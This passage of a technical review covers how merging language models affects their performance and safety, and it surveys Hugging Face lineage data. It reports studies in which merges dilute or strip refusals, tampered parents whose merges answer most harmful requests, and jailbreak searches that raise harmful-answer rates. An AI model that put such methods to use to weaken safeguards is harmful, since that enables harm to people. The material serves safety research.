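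Gilestro still argues that conflicting formats determine how much each merge harms performance, and that something else, which grows with each generation, determines when collapse begins. The conflict between these two tasks cannot have started the collapse, because the collapse began first. The two remaining possible causes are how long the adapters had trained and how many skills they held. The experiments cannot separate them because both increased together.

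Public lineages need not collapse in the same way, because people can test a merged model and discard it. Optional merging did almost as well as never merging. The collapse result is more relevant to an automated system that merges on a schedule without checking the outcome.

### When lineages become incompatible

Two animal populations that live apart for long enough can lose the ability to produce healthy offspring together. One cause is a Bateson-Dobzhansky-Muller incompatibility, a pair of genetic changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. In theory, the number of such pairs grows with the square of the divergence between the populations. If models worked this way, lineages fine-tuned separately for long enough would become impossible to merge.

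Gilestro looked for this effect in small image classifiers. Before averaging each pair, he matched up their hidden units so that a difference in ordering could not cause a failure. Two classifiers that had learned different labels for the same images still had an error barrier of about 0.50 after matching. As the share of conflicting labels rose, the merged model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

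Divergence without conflict did not harm merging. In these pairs, the two classifiers trained on separate classes for up to 6.4 times as long as their common base had trained. Each scored about 0.50 alone because it had forgotten the other's classes, but the classifier made by averaging them scored 0.955.

Language models gave a similar result. Two specialists learned opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as requests to sort a list without specifying the order. Their merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs, while the parents scored between 0.23 and 0.25. The parents' scores were low, so this is weaker evidence than the image experiment. When two specialists learned unrelated tasks, the merged model's accuracy rose from 0.76 after one pass through the training data to 0.95 after twelve.

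A merged model cannot give two contradictory answers to the same prompt, so if its parents disagree, it must be wrong by the standard of at least one. This part of the conclusion needs no experiment. The broader claim that divergence alone is harmless does depend on the experiments, and other researchers have found exceptions to it.

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and language specialists for 2 to 2,048 steps and merged them at each stage. The language specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2% at 256 steps to 81.9% at 2,048, while the accuracy of their merges fell by at least 2.4 points with every method except plain averaging. Horoi and colleagues trace the loss to a small number of difficult examples that models memorise late in training and forget when merged.

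Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found almost the reverse for adapters on newer Qwen3.5 models. They trained five specialists for up to five times as long as was best for each alone, then merged them. Plain averaging lost 14 to 23 points with the longest training. TIES improved, and at its best point it scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than with specialists trained for the usual time. The effect of longer training evidently depends on the merging method and on how the specialists learn, so Gilestro's pairs of adapters may be an unusually favourable case.

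Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct counterexample in their independent study, *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. They continued the original training of two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them still did no harm. They then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained each copy on up to a billion more tokens. Each copy improved in its own field, but the merged model scored 35.8% on general tests, compared with the base model's 56.1%.

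This experiment did not deliberately teach the two models conflicting answers. Another merge in the same study combined a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version, which presumably answers most questions the same way. The merged model scored 39.3%, while the base scored 68.1%. Lee and colleagues applied only half of the parents' average change, which put the merged model partway between the base and two parents that had moved far from it. The size of the changes may therefore explain the disagreement with Gilestro. Conflict can break a merge between lightly trained adapters, but models trained for much longer can fail to merge without any obvious conflict.

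### Predicting the merge penalty

If conflict between the parents causes the damage, comparing their answers should reveal the conflict before anyone merges them. Gilestro built 39 pairs of specialists that differed in how much they conflicted, how much training data they shared and how long they had trained. He asked both parents in each pair the same questions and counted how often their answers differed. The rank correlation between this count and the merge penalty was 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures put the pairs in the same order. When he predicted each training condition from the others, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.40.

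A correlation of this size can help someone choose between merge partners, but it can't guarantee that a particular merge will work. Counting only confident disagreements, which Gilestro had expected to work better, made almost no difference. Part of the correlation also comes from the experiment's design, because the merge penalty counts each parent as correct on its own task. If two parents learned contradictory answers to the same questions, any merged model must lose points.

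The study's most useful warning is that measures that use only the weights can be misleading. In a first set of pairs, the similarity in direction between the parents' weight changes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation fell to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that had trained on the same questions without conflicting, because the measure had been detecting shared training data. Earlier studies that lacked this control may have made the same mistake.

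Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, also found that the parents' behaviour is more informative about merging losses than their weights are. They merged all 28 pairs of eight Qwen2.5 specialists and measured the distance between the parents' internal representations of the same inputs. This distance tracked the loss of performance for four of the five merging methods, while four measures of conflict between weights did not track it for any method. In a merge of eight specialists, replacing the least compatible one cut the worst loss from 71% to 18% or 19%.

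Their explanation is geometric. If two parents' representations of an input are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the merged model's representation must be at least $\Delta/2$ from at least one of them (a squared distance of at least $\Delta^2/4$), whatever the merging method. This limit applies to internal representations, and only the experiments connect it to accuracy.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless predicted severe failures from the weights alone. Their score is

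$$c\sqrt{\bar I/K}$$

where $K$ is the number of parents, $\bar I$ is the average variance between their task vectors, and $c$ is how strongly the merge applies the average change. A high score flagged five of seven destructive merges and none of fifteen harmless ones. The researchers also predicted the outcomes of fourteen merges before testing them, most of them included in these counts, and twelve predictions were correct. The coding model and its instruction-tuned version were one of the two pairs that the score missed, because it looks for differences between parents and theirs were small.

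This does not directly contradict Gilestro's finding that distance between weights predicted nothing. The scores in the other study varied more than a thousandfold, and its destructive merges lost at least 14 points. His adapters probably differed much less in size, so a measure that detects a collapse could easily miss the smaller losses he was trying to predict.

The best predictor may also depend on the merging method, and a pair of models that merges well by one method may fail by another. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) compares measures based on weights, internal activity and gradients. Song and Zheng describe an analysis in which the useful measures for different merging methods overlapped by only 46.7%.

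The format of the test prompts also affects how much interference is measured. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) add up two specialists' separate effects on a model's predictions and measure interference as the merged model's departure from that total. On ordinary programming prompts, a pair trained on code and safety showed 6.9 points more interference than a pair trained on code and mathematics. With the same prompts in the training format, the difference shrank to 0.3 points. In a chat format that the specialists had never seen, it was 12.5 points. A merged model could therefore pass a test in the familiar format but behave differently once people use it. Counting disagreements between parents might miss the same problem.

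None of Gilestro's experiments measured safeguards, and his theory doesn't settle whether they survive merging. If only one parent learned to refuse harmful requests, averaging might dilute the refusals like any other skill. If one parent refuses a request that an uncensored parent answers, this is the kind of conflict that damaged his merges, but the theory cannot predict which response the merged model will give.

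Kozodoi and colleagues did include a safety specialist among the five parent models they merged. At 4 billion parameters, plain averaging produced models that refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests, while the best TIES merge refused 68.5%. This is consistent with dilution, and it suggests that a merging method can keep more of a single parent's refusals by preserving large changes from that parent.

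## Experiments on what merging does to safeguards

A model's refusals depend on its weights, so merging it with other models can preserve the refusals, weaken them, or produce a model that lacks them, as another parent did. Experiments have produced all three outcomes. In tests, some merges that included a model that refused harmful requests answered half of such requests, while others answered almost none. The difference depends largely on how many of the parents had safeguards and how much influence the merge gave each parent.

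### Which parents carry the safeguards

Developers of open-weight models often publish both a pre-trained version, which continues text and rarely refuses, and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests and decline harmful ones. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, tested both versions of Llama 3 8B on 659 requests meant to provoke harmful answers. The harmful-response rate was 77% for the pre-trained version and 1% for the instruction-tuned one.

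People fine-tune either version, so the parents of a merge may or may not have the developer's safety training. Let $\sigma$ be the change in weights that this training made, and suppose that $k$ of the $N$ parents have it. If all the parents descend from the same pre-trained model, their plain average is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\frac{k}{N}\,\sigma+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tau_i$$

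Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the pre-trained weights, and $\tau_i$ is the task vector of parent $i$, measured from whichever version its makers started with.

If the Cardiff clinic's medical and Welsh models both come from the instruction-tuned version, $k$ equals $N$ and the merge keeps all of $\sigma$, because both parents inherit the same safeguards and averaging identical changes leaves them intact. If only the medical model comes from the instruction-tuned version, averaging halves $\sigma$, as it does any change that only one of two parents has.

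Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards a parent inherited. That damage is part of $\tau_i$, so averaging divides it by $N$ as well. An uncensored parent therefore loses influence in a large merge for the same reason a lone safe parent does.

This arithmetic describes only the model's weights. A model with half of $\sigma$ won't necessarily refuse half as often, and methods such as TIES don't give every parent an equal share. Finding out how closely refusals follow the formula requires testing merged models.

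### Merges that share a safe base

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested merges in which the safeguards came from the base model. Each merge added one task vector to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B. The vector came from either a mathematics specialist or an uncensored model. They used four merging methods and five weights between 0.2 and 1, which gave 120 merged models in total. They sent each model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers both flagged it.

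Before merging, the harmful-response rate was 20% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. Adding the mathematics task vector never raised either rate, and at some weights the rates fell to 9% and 7%. Ma and colleagues traced most of this apparent improvement to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text, so it doesn't show that mathematics training makes a model safer. The results do suggest that adding a harmless skill can leave strong safeguards in place.

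The uncensored task vector raised the rate steadily, to 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama at the highest weight. Qwen's rate rose almost linearly, to about 26% at a weight of 0.2 and 46% at 0.6, where a straight line between the two ends would give 28% and 44%. Llama's rate rose more slowly at first, reaching 31% at a weight of 0.6.

Each parent in a plain average of five models also has a weight of 0.2. If the other four parents left Qwen's refusals intact, one uncensored parent would add roughly six percentage points to the harmful-response rate. This is an extrapolation, because none of these merges combined several fine-tuned models.

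In Mistral, by contrast, both task vectors raised the harmful-response rate, from 48% before merging to between 51% and 65%. The vector from the mathematics specialist raised it almost as much as the one from the uncensored model. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weaker safety training, which ordinary changes to the weights could disturb. Training on harmless data can weaken strong safeguards too. Adding a task vector from general instruction data to Qwen raised its rate from 20% to 28%.

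The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of one another. Kozodoi and colleagues found a large difference between TIES and plain averaging, but they merged five specialists. With a single task vector, TIES has no conflicts between parents to resolve, so the choice of method probably matters less.

### When only some parents refuse

The first systematic test of safeguards in merged models came two years earlier. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, combined instruction-tuned models that refused most harmful requests with specialist models that refused far fewer. Their merges included Mistral 7B with MAmmoTH, a model for science and mathematics; Llama 3 8B with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model; and Mistral with both MAmmoTH and the mathematics model WizardMath.

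A classifier judged the models' responses to 1,733 unsafe prompts. The table shows the percentage judged harmful for merges made with DARE and TIES. The methods differ only in how their settings were chosen.

| Model or method | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama and OpenBioLLM | Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, in the order named | 8.5, 35.2 | 2.1, 51.7 | 8.4, 20.0, 35.0 |
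| Search through a grid of settings | 27.1 | 10.7 | 27.2 |
| Evolutionary search scored on specialist questions | 39.4 | 19.9 | 51.7 |
| Evolutionary search scored on specialist and safety questions | 21.7 | 3.9 | 18.9 |

The grid search produced merges whose rates of harmful answers were between those of their parents, as dilution would predict. The evolutionary search did worse when it was scored only on specialist questions, and in two of the three cases the merged model gave more harmful answers than any of its parents. The three-parent merge answered over half the unsafe prompts, although its worst parent answered about a third. It still scored 57.0% on a test of science reasoning, almost the same as MAmmoTH, so the model had not simply broken down.

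Part of the explanation may lie in what the researchers used as a base. They subtracted the instruction-tuned model's weights from the specialist's. If a specialist never had the developer's safety training, this subtraction puts $-\sigma$ into its task vector. Adding the vector with weight $\lambda$ then gives

$$\theta_{\text{pre}}+\sigma+\lambda(\tau-\sigma)=\theta_{\text{pre}}+(1-\lambda)\sigma+\lambda\tau$$

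With two such specialists, the merge keeps $1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ of the safety change. If the weights add up to more than one, this amount is negative, and the merge moves beyond the pre-trained model in the direction opposite to safety training. Akiba and colleagues' search chose such weights, which added up to nearly two. This explanation is uncertain for the three-parent merge, since WizardMath had some safeguards and TIES does not simply add task vectors.

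Hammoud and colleagues then made refusal part of the search's goal. An uncensored model wrote unsafe questions, the parent models answered them, and a classifier picked out the refusals to use as target answers. Each specialist model also wrote and answered questions in its own field. The researchers searched for merge settings that reproduced both sets of answers, using a thousand examples of each.

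For Llama and OpenBioLLM, adding the safety questions cut the harmful-response rate from 19.9% to 3.9%, close to Llama's own 2.1%. Accuracy on biology questions stayed at 73.8%, higher than either parent's. The best merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH still had a harmful-response rate of 21.7%, compared with Mistral's 8.5%. Mistral may have had weak safeguards to pass on, since a later version was the least safe base model that Ma and colleagues tested, though on a different set of prompts.

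The rate also depended on how much weight each goal received. In the Llama experiment with TIES, the rate was 4.0% when specialist questions had 0.3 times the weight of safety questions. Weighting them equally raised it to 11.1% without improving accuracy. Better specialist questions also helped. When the researchers replaced model-written questions with real biomedical ones, the rate fell from 20.2% to 10.3%, before they had added any safety questions. A poor fitness function can therefore select for unsafe merges unintentionally.

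This repair needs at least one parent that refuses, because the method discards any unsafe question that every parent answers. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the parents. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that parents can be altered so that each still refuses most harmful requests but their merges answer 71.9% to 85.4% of them. Merges of the unaltered models answered 1.9% to 24.0%.

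### The "safety floor" argument

Instruction tuning tends to make a model overconfident, so that it may give an answer 90% probability when it is right only a third of the time. Some people try to correct this by merging the tuned model with its own pre-trained version. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that this reduces overconfidence and often improves accuracy. Since merging also dilutes the safety training, they measured its effect on safety for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

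The experiments used two tests. ToxiGen covers hateful language about minority groups, and a higher score means a safer model. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and a higher score means more hazardous knowledge.

| Instruction-tuned share | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pre-trained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
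| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

When pre-trained weights made up 10% of the merge, Gemma lost about two thirds of the improvement on ToxiGen that instruction tuning had brought, and Qwen lost all of it. Proportional dilution would have removed only a tenth. Yet when Ma and colleagues merged the same Qwen model with an uncensored model weighted at 0.2, the harmful-response rate rose only about a seventh of the way to the highest value. How much a diluted safeguard weakens evidently depends on the behaviour tested and on the other parent model.

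The test may exaggerate the drop. Gemma's ToxiGen score barely changes as the instruction-tuned share rises from 0% to 50%, which suggests the test cannot distinguish these models. Neither test measures whether a model refuses a harmful request.

Hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat, varying by no more than about four points for either family. This would be expected if safety training mostly teaches a model to withhold knowledge instead of erasing it. The result offers little reassurance, because a model with the same knowledge and fewer refusals is more useful to someone planning harm.

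Hu and colleagues argue that merging a pre-trained model with its instruction-tuned version adds no new risk. They call the pre-trained model a "safety floor", reasoning that anyone can already download it and that the merge must be at least as safe. Their own results don't fully support the claim that merges are at least as safe. All of the Qwen merges scored slightly below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen, and most merges in both families scored slightly above both parents on hazardous knowledge. The differences are small and could be noise, but they are not evidence of a strict floor.

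A more important problem is that a pre-trained model is hard to use. Gemma's pre-trained version followed 19.4% of the instructions in a standard test, while its instruction-tuned version followed 77.1%. The merge with 90% instruction-tuned weights followed 76.2%, but its ToxiGen score was much closer to the pre-trained model's. Someone who wants harmful help could reasonably prefer this merge to either parent, so the public availability of the pre-trained model does not show that the merge adds no risk.

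The argument becomes weaker still with three or more parents, a case that Hu and colleagues did not test. Suppose one parent is uncensored, another has extensive chemistry knowledge, and a third follows long instructions well. The pre-trained model they share may refuse nothing and still lack the merged model's abilities. It therefore limits how few refusals a model can have without limiting how capable an unrestrained descendant can become.

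A merged model can be less safe than any of its parents, so the argument fails even if the least safe parent is public. The three-parent merge by Hammoud and colleagues gave harmful answers to 51.7% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 35.0% for its worst parent. A narrower version of the argument still holds for people who already have a capable uncensored model. Merging that model doesn't make it more likely to answer harmful requests, so the added danger must come from skills in the other parents.

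### When one parent's change is much larger

Equal weights in a merge do not guarantee equal influence. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) show this with two safety specialists in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to rate how harmful medical prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 3, and another to refuse requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, then merged the two with equal weights. All figures in the table are percentages.

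| Model | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harm ratings correct | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before fine-tuning | 28.7 | 0.3 | 92.9 |
| Rating specialist | 0.8 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 88.0 | 0.8 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 81.1 | 12.7 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 81.2 | 12.9 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 0.6 | 74.3 |
| DARE and TIES | 85.3 | 0.8 | 72.9 |

The merge halved both task vectors, but refusals almost fully survived while the rating skill collapsed. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, so they did not simply cancel each other out. The refusal vector was much longer, with a length between 0.84 and 1.41 in each layer, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the rating vector. Even when halved, the refusal vector was longer than the original rating vector in every layer. TIES favours large changes, so it preserved refusals slightly better than plain averaging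 did and destroyed the rating skill completely.

The merged models may still have recognised harm despite their low rating scores. Random guessing among four ratings would get about 25% right, so a score of 0.6% suggests that a model is not giving ratings. A model that refuses a prompt gives no rating, even if it recognises the danger. The specialists had learned incompatible ways to respond, and the merged models responded like the specialist that training had changed more.

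The difference in size came partly from the training data. The refusal specialist learned from about 262,000 examples and the rating specialist from 9,000, so Choudhary and colleagues trained another refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. This specialist refused 77.0% of disguised requests, but its plain average with the rating specialist refused 58.8%. With DARE and TIES, the refusal rate fell to 29.2%, while the share of correct ratings rose to 20.0%. The results support the idea that a larger change is better preserved when merging dilutes it, though the new specialist was also worse at refusing before the merge.

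The experiment covers only one pair of specialists and a very small model, but it helps explain why the size of each parent's changes matters as well as the number of parents. If safety training makes a large change in one parent, its refusals may survive averaging. The same should apply to a large change that removes a parent's refusals. Keeping refusals can also make a merged model less useful if they spread to ordinary questions. All four merges answered fewer harmless requests than Gemma had before fine-tuning.

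### Merging to restore lost safeguards

Fine-tuning often weakens safeguards unintentionally, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. One simple repair is to take a weighted average of the fine-tuned model and the instruction-tuned model it came from. This shrinks the task vector, which contains both the new skill and the damage to safeguards. The repair works if the smaller change is still enough for the skill but no longer disrupts refusals.

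Farn, Su and colleagues tried this on three models and four tasks in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024). The most dramatic case was Llama 3 8B trained on conversations between doctors and patients. This training raised the model's harmful-response rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, from 0% to 30.1%, and merging lowered it to 0.3%. On HEx-PHI, which covers eleven kinds of prohibited request, merging lowered the rate from 38.9% to 4.1%. The quality of the medical answers did not decline.

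The benefit was often smaller. For Qwen2.5 7B with the same medical training, merging reduced the HEx-PHI rate only from 12.4% to 11.1%. The rate was 9.1% before medical training, so merging had a smaller increase to reverse. The method also made a difference for the medical Llama model, whose rate remained at 23% with DARE and 24% with SLERP. Farn and colleagues chose the fine-tuned model's weight for each method by task performance, not safety, so the methods may have kept different shares of the changes from medical training.

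Thakkar and colleagues propose MergeAlign, a method for specialists built from a pre-trained model that never had safeguards. It uses task arithmetic to add two task vectors to the pre-trained model, one from the instruction-tuned version and one from the specialist. It adds both at full strength so that the safety change is not diluted.

MergeAlign reduced the harmful-response rate of a medical model based on Llama 3 8B from 70.3% to 1.7% on the 659 provocative requests. The model's average score on medical tests fell only from 61.4% to 61.3%. A finance model's harmful-response rate fell from 47.1% to 2.1%, with a similarly small loss of performance in finance. Thakkar and colleagues got worse results with weights below one.

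They also compared MergeAlign with training the medical model on human preferences about safe answers. On another set of unsafe prompts, 0.3% of the merged model's responses were harmful, compared with 10.5% after training all of the medical model's weights, which also reduced medical accuracy more than merging did. A better training run might narrow this gap, but the merge took only a few minutes on one processor.

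MergeAlign failed on a Qwen2.5 mathematics model, which lost both mathematical skill and safety. A coding model from the same family became safer with little loss of skill. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning may be unusually sensitive to weight changes.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) restores safeguards only in the layers where fine-tuning seems to have damaged them. It first trains a second copy of the model on harmful requests paired with safe responses, then measures how closely each layer's fine-tuning change matches the direction in which the developer's safety training moved that layer. If the match falls below a chosen threshold, it blends that layer with the same layer from the safe copy. Other layers keep their fine-tuned weights.

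After training on school mathematics, Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses 27.8% of the time on one test and 16.4% on another. SafeMERGE reduced these rates to 7.5% and 5.7%, while accuracy in mathematics fell only from 27.4% to 27.0%. For Qwen2 7B, the rate on the first test fell from 25.3% to 8.2%. This was below the 18.2% measured before mathematics training, so the safe copy had evidently added safeguards as well as restoring lost ones. Blending only some layers also protected the new skill. On a biomedical task, Llama 2 was 72.2% accurate after SafeMERGE but 57.1% accurate after RESTA, an earlier repair method that Djuhera and colleagues used for comparison.

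Ma and colleagues tested a related repair on merges with an uncensored parent, removing the part of that parent's task vector that appears likely to weaken refusals. The harmful-response rate fell from 46% to 18% for Qwen and from 31% to 18% for Llama, about the same as before merging, with no loss in mathematics. SafeMERGE did equally well in a direct comparison. But when the uncensored parent came from a different kind of training, the repair lowered the rate only from 47% to 45%. A repair designed for one kind of damage therefore may not work when a merge includes a model of unknown origin.

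### Why plain requests are not enough

Most of these experiments present each harmful request once, in fixed wording. A user can rephrase a request or use a program to search for wording that the model won't refuse. Farn and colleagues did not test such attacks, so the low harmful-response rates they report apply only to direct requests.

Ma and colleagues found that models with similar scores on plain requests could differ greatly when an automated search looked for wording that would draw a harmful response. On a sample of 50 harmful requests, the search doubled the harmful-response rate of unmerged Qwen from 24% to 48%. The rates for Qwen's merges with the mathematics specialist rose from 10–24% to 28–38%. The search made little difference for Llama, whose mathematics merges never exceeded 12%.

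A second attack used six public prompt templates and counted as successful if any of them worked. Under this attack, the Qwen merges that had looked safe gave harmful answers to 66–76% of requests, compared with 22–24% for the Llama ones. Each figure is imprecise because there were only 50 requests, but the difference between the two families appeared under every attack the researchers tried on both.

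Repair did not always make a merged model much harder to attack. For the Mistral merge with an uncensored parent, it restored Mistral's modest tendency to refuse plain requests, returning the rate to the original 48%, but the rate under the automated search fell only from 68% to 66%.

Gemma 2 9B gave the most misleading result on plain requests. After being merged with a mathematics specialist, it gave harmful responses to only 2% of them, the lowest rate among the six model families and sizes in the study, but the template attack raised the rate to 60%. Unmerged Gemma had a rate of 64% under the same attack, so the merge did not cause this weakness. A shared base can pass the same hidden weakness to every parent and to any model merged from them.

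## Merged models in public repositories

Researchers made most of the merges in these experiments to test them. People also merge models for their own purposes and upload the results, mostly to Hugging Face. Its records give some idea of how common merged models are and which models they were made from. The records suggest that merging is a minor way of adapting models and a minor source of uncensored ones, but they depend on what uploaders choose to disclose, and merges are especially easy to miss.

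### How family trees become networks

Hugging Face keeps a structured record for every model, with fields for its licence, languages and task. Someone who uploads an adapted model can also name its parent in the record and state whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, a quantized copy, an adapter or a merge. In 2025, Laufer and colleagues downloaded the records of 1.86 million public models, along with about 1.25 million model cards, the descriptions uploaders write for other users. They then drew an arrow from every named parent to its child.

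When models are produced only by fine-tuning, their family history forms a tree, but a merged model descends from each of its parents. If the Cardiff clinic uploaded its merged model and named both parents, two branches that had split at the base model would rejoin, turning the tree into a network. Anyone tracing a flaw back from the clinic's model would have two lines to follow, or four if both parents were also two-parent merges. After ten generations of such merges there could be 1,024 lines, although many would lead back to the same few models.

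Partly for this reason, Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparisons of related models. Excluding merges, they counted 191,072 fine-tuning links, and in 40,922 of these, about a fifth, the parent was itself a fine-tuned model. When they included merges but followed only the first parent listed for each, they found some lineages nearly 40 generations deep, though a new generation can be just a compressed copy of the previous model.

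Laufer and colleagues found that merges on Hugging Face were "considerably more rare" than other kinds of derivative. They suggest that if merging becomes more popular, it could link nearly all the models on the site into one family. That seems unlikely with current methods, because most merges combine models that already belong to the same family.

### Looser licences and thinner documentation

Developers can attach conditions to an open-weight model through its licence, but these conditions often disappear from the records as people adapt the model. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 recorded links between parent and child models. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models restricts certain uses, such as sexually explicit chatbots, and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to pass on the same agreement. When a Gemma derivative has a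 different licence, that licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes such conditions.

To see whether the licence changes had a general direction, the researchers ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran from earlier to later in the order. The best order fit 84% of the changes, compared with slightly more than half if the changes had been random. The licences near the start were mostly restrictive, including Gemma's and several of Meta's Llama licences. Those near the end were generally more permissive, though one forbids commercial use and another limits what people may do with the model.

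A new licence label on a derivative model does not by itself cancel the original terms, but someone who downloads the derivative may never learn of them. Merging complicates this because the parent models can have different licences and the record lists only one.

Documentation also shrinks by half from parent model to child, or about 5,000 characters on average. Laufer and colleagues found wording that marks text as automatically generated only in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters, not in those of merged models, so it probably comes from the software people use to train those models and adapters.

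Information about training data has also become scarcer. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. People who merge models therefore often cannot find out what data the parent models were trained on.

### Vision as a test of new abilities

Repository records include a label for a merged model's task but do not measure how well the model performs. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same data to study one change of task, from text-only generation to vision-language models, which work with both images and text. Cebrian counted how often links from a parent labeled for text generation led to a child with a vision-language label.

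| Type of link | Links from text-generation parents | Links to a vision-language model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22,928 | 50 | 0.218% |
| Merging | 11,594 | 12 | 0.104% |
| Quantization | 10,487 | 14 | 0.133% |
| Adapter | 97 | 1 | 1.031% |

A merge has one link for each parent, so a merge of six text models counts six times. This helps explain why the number of merge links looks high for a rare practice. The links in the table make up only about 1.5% of the 3.02 million relations in the data, so their proportions may not reflect how common each type is.

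Only 12 of 11,594 links appear to show a merge gaining vision, and even these may be labelling errors. Quantization stores weights less precisely, which cannot give a model vision, yet 14 quantized copies had a vision-language label although their parents had a text label. Most likely, either the parent or the copy had the wrong label, and Cebrian warns that the task labels are noisy. The rate for merging is no higher than the rate for quantization, so labelling errors alone could explain the 12 links.

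The vision ability may also have come from another parent. Cebrian's count requires only that one parent be a text model, so it would include a merge of a text model with a vision-language model. In that case, merging would have passed on an existing ability rather than created one.

The structure of vision-language models is one reason to expect so few cases. These models usually have an extra component, called a vision encoder, that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. Text models have no weights for this component, so averaging them cannot produce it. Someone has to add a vision encoder and train it, or start from a parent model that already has one.

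Adding vision is an unusually demanding test of merging, however. A merge that combined medical knowledge with Welsh, or chemistry knowledge with a lack of refusals, would keep its parents' text-generation label. The data are good evidence that merging does not give text models a new kind of input, but they cannot show how often it produces useful or dangerous combinations of text skills.

Cebrian also found that 94.5% of fine-tuned vision-language models with a recorded parent came from a parent that could already handle images. About 60% of all vision-language models had no recorded parent, although missing records inflate that share. One model from the South Korean company Naver was the parent in 28% of the fine-tuning links between vision-language models, and the top three parents accounted for 49%.

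A few developers built models that could process images, and other people then adapted those models many times. This resembles the founder effect in biology, in which the traits of the few individuals who start a new population become common in it. If dangerous abilities spread this way, the release of a capable new base model would matter more than the merges people later make from it. But abilities that need no new component could spread differently.

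### Merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Merged models crowded the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024, and Hugging Face began hiding them from its default view. A user called gate369, whose merges had reached first place several times, objected in a forum thread titled *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*. Another user replied that hundreds of merges based on Mistral 7B outscored much larger models but performed far worse in practice. That user estimated that an unmerged Mistral model scoring 66.7 performed about as well as merges scoring around 76.

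A member of the leaderboard's staff said it was almost impossible to trace a merge's ancestry clearly. Some entries were "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", and others combined several models fine-tuned on nearly the same data. This made it hard to tell whether an ancestor had been trained on the test questions, a problem known as contamination. The staff had also noticed that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, models often scored well on tests but did not perform as well in actual use.

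Several users suspected that merged models combine the contamination of their parents. This is plausible, because if two parents had each memorised different test answers, their merge might keep some of both, as it can with other skills. But merging also takes so little compute that people can make hundreds of merges, and the best-ranked will partly have been lucky, which can inflate the top scores even without contamination. The discussion offers only informal comparisons, which cannot separate the two causes. Either would make a high leaderboard rank weak evidence that a merged model is better than its parents.

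Hiding merges also depended on people labelling them. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, the user fblgit pointed out entries that were described as merges but labelled as non-merges on the leaderboard. One was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and fblgit reported more among the top 50. The staff replied that they had asked people to label their merges and would flag any cases that users reported. Uploaders had a reason not to label their merges, since the default view made labelled merges harder to find.

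When people do record ancestry, it helps predict how a model will score. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, studied up to 2,934 models from the second version of the leaderboard, including fine-tuned and merged ones. Their simplest method predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly by averaging the results of its close relatives. A more elaborate method, which treats relatives as similar but not identical, raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that ignored ancestry.

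This suggests that a merged model's scores can be partly predicted from its parents, but the same may not be true of its abilities, because related models can share memorised test answers as well as skills. The tests also did not measure how models respond to harmful requests.

### A repository of three million models

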